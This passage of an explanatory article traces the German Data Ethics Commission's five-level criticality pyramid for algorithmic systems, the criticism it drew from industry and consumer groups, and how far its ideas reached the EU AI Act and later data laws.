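The commission's summary does not assign credit scoring to a particular level, but the criteria suggest the upper part of the pyramid. A wrong score can prevent a family from getting a mortgage, and it can disadvantage people because of where they live. The appropriate level also depends on who calculates the score. If one bank uses its own score as one consideration among several, a rejected applicant can apply to another bank. If most banks buy their scores from the same agency, the same mistake can affect the applicant at all of them, and the agency's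 market power is a further reason for a higher level. Level 3 seems reasonable for the bank and Level 4 for the agency.

Several of the commission's other proposals would help the applicant. It called for a much more detailed legal framework for profiling and scoring. It wanted people to have a right to meaningful information about a system's logic as soon as someone profiles them, whether or not a decision follows. In some areas, it said, operators should also have to explain the individual decision. It also suggested extending protection against discrimination to group characteristics that current law does not cover, which might include a postcode.

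### A European regulation and its supervisors

The commission wanted the EU to adopt a Regulation on Algorithmic Systems with common rules for all sectors. An algorithmic system can damage property or health, or undermine equal treatment, without using any personal data, so adding a chapter to the GDPR would not have been enough. More specific EU and national laws would apply the same idea of criticality to particular fields, such as medicine or finance. *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), the federal data protection commissioner's (BfDI) page on the English summary, describes the general direction as a human-centred "European way" in the race for future technologies.

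Operators would have to label systems from Level 2 upwards, so that people know when and to what extent an algorithm is involved. This duty would apply at every level if people could mistake a machine for a human in an ethically relevant way. The published risk assessment would cover dangers to self-determination, privacy, physical integrity, property and equal treatment. It would also report error rates, for particular groups where necessary, which journalists and researchers could check.

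Existing authorities would do most of the supervising because they already know the institutions they oversee, such as banks and hospitals. A new national centre of competence for algorithmic systems would support them with technical and legal expertise. The commission also wanted competitors and consumer associations to be able to sue, and it considered a binding code of conduct that operators must follow or explain why they do not.

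The commission classed official uses of algorithmic systems as particularly sensitive and said they needed at least a comprehensive risk assessment. It would let courts and parliaments use such systems only for peripheral tasks. But it saw great potential for them in administration, especially in the provision of benefits, and wanted the law to permit more fully automated procedures there. It also objected to machines that enforce every rule without exception, and asked for designs that let a person override them in individual cases.

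The commission wanted people or companies to pay for damage caused by algorithmic systems. It rejected the "electronic person", under which a highly autonomous machine would have legal personality and be liable itself. The commission considered this idea ethically indefensible if it rests on an analogy between humans and machines, and thought it would solve none of the problems if it merely means a new kind of company. It argued that a bank that leaves credit checks to an autonomous system should be at least as liable to its customers for the system's mistakes as for an employee's. It also expected product liability law, which dated from the 1980s, to need changes.

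### Who decides the level?

A system's level determines whether its operator needs a licence or nothing at all, so the boundaries between levels matter. The commission described the levels with words such as "some" and "significant" potential for harm, but did not say where one becomes the other or how to combine severity and likelihood into one result. It also counted the reversibility of a decision under likelihood, although being impossible to undo mainly makes a mistake more severe.

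A pricing program that overcharges two million customers by one euro each does the same total damage as a dosing program that injures two patients at a cost of a million euros each. The criteria include the importance of the right at risk and the harm to each individual, so they support the intuition that the dosing program is worse. But they don't specify how much worse it is, or whether the two programs belong on different levels.

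In the commission's defence, it called the five levels a first step and asked the legislature to develop a proper test from its criteria. Laws often use terms such as "significant", which authorities and courts interpret case by case. A precise formula would also have been hard to justify after one year of work, and companies would soon have designed their products to stay just below the threshold.

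It is less clear who would apply the test. The commission made operators responsible for the risk assessment, but only from Level 2 upwards. An operator would therefore have to assess the risk to find out whether an assessment was required, and it would save money by concluding that it was not. A supervisor could correct a wrong classification if it knew about the system. But a system that its operator has placed on Level 1 has no special oversight or label, so the supervisor might learn of it only after it has caused harm.

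A legislature could close this gap by assigning types of systems to levels itself. Operators would then know their duties in advance, but the law would take less account of context, and a small shop might face the same rules for personalised prices as a dominant platform. Wendehorst raised this choice about the EU's later draft law: "Who makes the risk assessment? Each provider or user, or the legislator?"

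## How was the report received, and how much of it reached EU law?

Outside readers quickly noticed that the boundaries between the levels were unclear. Meyer's *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon* (2019) reported that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed some of the commission's ideas but found others "blurry". The group argued that thousands of systems already existed and that several might fall between categories. Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019) ("Final Report of the Data Ethics Commission") collected academics' comments for journalists. Most of the academics liked the report, but a professor of media and algorithms in Paderborn doubted that five simple levels could capture so much complexity, and an information systems researcher in Münster asked who would set the levels and whether that process would be democratic.

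Some in the technology industry rejected the report's whole approach. Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a Brussels think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology companies, said that EU rules inspired by the report would be "a blueprint on what to do to fail in the digital economy". Hansen, the commission member, told Meyer that regulation also helps companies, because they then know what guarantees to demand from their suppliers.

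### Bitkom and the drinks machine

Bitkom (2020), Germany's digital industry association, published the most detailed criticism on 2 April 2020. It agreed with the commission on several data questions, especially the commission's rejection of data ownership. It objected to the part on algorithms because it thought the commission treated the technology itself as dangerous. It wrote that ascribing a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine would not build trust in digital applications.

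The commission put the drinks machine on Level 1, which requires no special measures, so the example does not support Bitkom's complaint. Bitkom acknowledges this later in the same document and makes a better argument, that if a drinks machine is the standard for harmless software, regulators might conclude that anything riskier needs supervision. Its strongest example is dynamic pricing, where a Level 2 risk assessment would burden a start-up more than a large retailer.

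Bitkom also thought the commission had ignored how likely harm is. This was wrong, because likelihood is half of the commission's definition of criticality. But Bitkom was right that a risk assessment should consider what would happen without the algorithm. A bank's scoring program may discriminate less than the loan officers it replaces, and a rating of the program alone would not show this.

Bitkom suggested three tiers instead. The law would expressly permit harmless uses and prohibit critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the bans. It would allow everything in between if the company took adequate technical and organisational precautions, and uses that followed a code of conduct for the sector could count as harmless. This would be cheaper for business but leave the hardest cases largely to codes that the industry helps to write.

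### Ten recommendations, six months later

The consumer federation vzbv, which had held a seat on the commission, had the opposite worry. Its *Evaluierung* ("Evaluation", 29 April 2020) covers ten recommendations, out of 75, that the federation considered essential. For each, vzbv explained who had to act and rated the plans of the German government and the European Commission on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented".

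| vzbv's rating | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Not implemented | Individual explanations of decisions; published risk assessments; a national centre of competence |
| Hardly implemented | Stricter rules for profiling and scoring; anonymisation; data trust schemes; risk-based regulation; labelling |
| Partly implemented | Data portability; documentation and logging |

No recommendation reached either of the top two ratings. vzbv concluded that the German government and the EU were falling well short, and suspected strong pressure from business. The ratings are a poor guide to the report as a whole, because vzbv chose recommendations that matter to consumers and had helped to write them. vzbv also issued the ratings only six months after the report was published, when there were strategies to assess but hardly any draft laws. They are more useful as a list to check against the laws that followed.

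### From two classes to four

Most of vzbv's criticism concerned the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020. The White Paper mentions the German proposal for a five-level pyramid, alongside a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme, as evidence that national rules might fragment the single market. The Commission therefore knew of the pyramid, but the passage does not present it as a model.

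The European Commission's own plan was simpler. An AI application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would normally meet only the first condition. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector. The new mandatory requirements would apply only to high-risk applications, and existing law would cover the rest.

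vzbv called this approach binary because it had no steps between high risk and everything else. The federation also objected to the list of sectors. An online marketplace might use personality analyses based on social media to decide whom to admit, and if online trade was not on the list, the new requirements would not apply.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Criticality of AI Systems in their respective Application Contexts*, a white paper by the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, describes four risk levels in the proposal, from minimal to unacceptable. In July 2021 Wendehorst told an audience in Trier that the proposal reflected many of the Data Ethics Commission's points, but that the similar pyramid and colours should not distract from "very important differences". She said it lacked explanations for the people affected, individual rights,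 and a stronger focus on consumers and society.

### The pyramid and the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after Parliament and the member states had changed the proposal considerably.

| | Criticality pyramid (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Algorithmic systems of every kind | AI systems; software that only follows rules written by people is outside |
| Levels | Five | Four in the usual account, plus rules for general-purpose models |
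| Who classifies | Operators and supervisors, using a test set by the legislature | The legislature lists high-risk uses; providers can claim narrow exceptions |
| Approval before use | Possible from Level 3 | Usually the provider's own assessment; independent bodies check some biometric systems and regulated products |
| Live oversight | Possible at Level 4 | None; providers keep logs, monitor their systems and report serious incidents |
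| Bans | Any use with untenable potential for harm | A fixed list of practices, such as social scoring |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Separate duties, with more for models that pose systemic risk |

The commission would have covered a hospital program that runs on ten fixed rules, but such a program is probably not an AI system under the Act. The Act also exempts military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, Hansen's example of Level 5.

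The number of levels matters less than it seems, because the Act puts most of its duties on one level. An exam-grading program and a system that assesses asylum applications therefore face largely the same requirements, whereas the commission wanted duties to increase in several steps. vzbv's word "binary" still fits this part of the law fairly well. Gil Gasiola also argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the familiar picture of a pyramid does not fully describe how the Act classifies systems.

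The legislature listed the high-risk uses itself rather than leaving the first classification to operators. But the high-risk rules do not apply to a use missing from the list, however powerful the company behind it. The clearest example is personalised pricing in online shops, which Hansen had put on Level 3 or 4.

The EU did not adopt the commission's idea of a licence either. In *Digitales Risiko* ("Digital Risk"), a study of risk-based regulation, Klaus (2025) finds that legislators rejected prior official approval in the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In 2021 Wendehorst had asked whether it was appropriate to require outside assessment for so few systems. Legislators did respond to some of her other questions. The proposed AI Act banned social scoring only by public authorities, and the final ban also covers companies.

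Neither the pyramid nor the 2021 proposal suited general-purpose models, which can write a poem or screen job applicants. The pyramid rates a system in its context of use, and such a model has thousands of contexts. Bitkom raised a similar objection in 2020, arguing that developers build an algorithm for one purpose, adapt it to another and later combine it with other software in a new setting. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and according to Klaus, negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models only in the final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. The chapter presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if developers used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a threshold that does not depend on how the model is used.

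### A credit applicant under the Act

Credit scoring shows what these differences mean for one person. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gives its clients information about people's creditworthiness, as cep's *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* ("Data Protection Limits on Scoring") explains. Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application because of an agency's score.

Under Annex III of the Act, AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The agency therefore has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. It certifies its own compliance. The bank has to tell the applicant that it uses such a system, assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify the supervisory authority of the result, but does not have to publish the assessment. The applicant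 can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and complain to the authority.

The 2021 proposal lacked a right to an explanation, one of the three recommendations that vzbv had rated "not implemented". The final law moved towards the commission's position on this point. In other respects, the applicant gets less protection than the pyramid could have provided. A dominant agency needs no licence and faces no stricter rules than a small one, and no authority monitors its system through a live interface. Some scores also come from fairly simple statistical formulas, and it is unclear whether all of these count as AI.

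Data protection law fills part of the gap. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the lender relies heavily on the score. This is close to what the commission wanted for algorithm-driven decisions. But the judges were interpreting a regulation from 2016, so the ruling is no evidence that the commission influenced them.

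### What became of the data proposals

In *Datenethikkommission revisited* ("The Data Ethics Commission Revisited", January 2024), Wendehorst compared the 75 recommendations with later legislation. She concluded that lawmakers had addressed the overwhelming majority in some form, and that most of the action had come from the EU. In Germany, she saw action almost only where interest groups applied considerable pressure.

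On the data side, Wendehorst's best example is the Data Act, in which she thinks the EU adopted the commission's concept of rights in data that several parties generate together. The law has applied since September 2025, so a farmer with a connected tractor can now demand its readings and have the manufacturer pass them to an independent repair shop, subject to safeguards for trade secrets. But she also observed that the Data Act and other laws depart from the commission's advice to introduce access rights cautiously. Bitkom would presumably agree, since it rejected general access rights in 2020.

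The Data Governance Act regulates intermediaries that help people and companies share data. According to Wendehorst, its model of data trusteeship differs from the Data Ethics Commission's. The law relies mainly on neutrality, so an intermediary may not exploit the data for its own purposes. The commission also had in mind trustees who would actively manage data and consent for a client. A neutral service prevents the abuse that the commission feared, but people may still have to handle consent requests themselves.

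In her Freiburg speech, Woopen left open what should happen if too few people agree to share their health records. The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, goes furthest in answering that question. It will let researchers apply for access to health data without asking each patient. Patients can opt out, although member states may limit that right for certain purposes in the public interest. Most of these rules apply from 2029.

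Wendehorst's list of unsolved problems includes digital estates, privacy-friendly design, attributing an AI system's actions to a person or company, and personalised risk assessments, the insurance problem that had worried Woopen. The AI Act classifies systems that set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but it omits the limit the commission wanted on the difference between personalised and ordinary rates.

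### How much influence did the pyramid have?

Wendehorst said that the laws agree with the recommendations and that EU legislators had drawn on the commission's theoretical concepts, including the criticality pyramid. She co-chaired the commission, so she has an interest in its success, but she is also well placed to know. At a Science Media Center press briefing in the winter of 2025–26, she said that she had at times been closely involved in the early stages of the AI Act. Her involvement makes a direct influence more plausible, though it could have been her own as much as the commission's.

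The independent evidence is weaker. The White Paper shows that officials knew of the pyramid in February 2020 but still proposed only two classes. By April 2021 they had four and presented them as a pyramid. This fits the theory that the German scheme persuaded them, and vzbv had publicly asked for it in the meantime. But other models were available. Bitkom had pointed to Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, which already sorted government systems into four levels.

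The Act's mechanisms come from earlier European law, which has long sorted medical devices into risk classes, with stricter checks for the more dangerous ones. Klaus uses the medical devices regulation as the standard of comparison throughout his study. The GDPR already required an impact assessment where data processing was likely to create a high risk. Self-assessment, technical standards and independent testing bodies come from product safety law. Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, trace many of the Act's weaknesses to the attempt to combine this product safety approach with protecting fundamental rights and promoting a competitive market.

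The pyramid probably helped to establish the idea that AI rules should have several levels and that most software needs no such rules. There is little sign that it shaped the duties at each level. The EU left out the commission's most distinctive instruments, licences and live oversight.

### Delays in Brussels and Berlin

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The credit-scoring rules will therefore apply more than eight years after the commission presented its report. The amendment also banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people, from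 2 December 2026.

At the Science Media Center briefing, Wendehorst still defended the risk-based approach but called the Act's definition of an AI system completely unclear and said the European Commission's guidelines had made it worse. In 2021 she had thought it pointless to argue about the definition of AI. That argument became unavoidable once the EU chose to regulate AI rather than algorithmic systems, because the definition now determines whether the law applies. At the briefing, she also called the rules for generative AI a makeshift repair and wondered whether they would work for AI agents.

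Germany was also late. It missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities, as Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) note in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* ("Comments on the Draft Law Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1689"). Under the ministry's draft from autumn 2025, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, would be the main authority, while specialist authorities would keep areas such as medical devices and finance. The draft also provides for a coordination and competence centre, similar to the one that the commission had proposed and whose absence vzbv had regretted in 2020.

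The draft creates a special chamber within the Federal Network Agency for AI in policing, border control and the courts. Braun and colleagues doubt that it would be independent enough to satisfy EU law and would prefer the federal data protection commissioner. The ministry argued that data protection authorities lack experience with product regulation and that a single authority would avoid conflicting interpretations. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder, also told the Science Media Center briefing that the arrangement might violate EU law. He added that the authorities need enough money to advise companies as well as supervise them. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, pointed out that the public service puts IT experts, often on temporary contracts, on the same pay grade as grammar school teachers.
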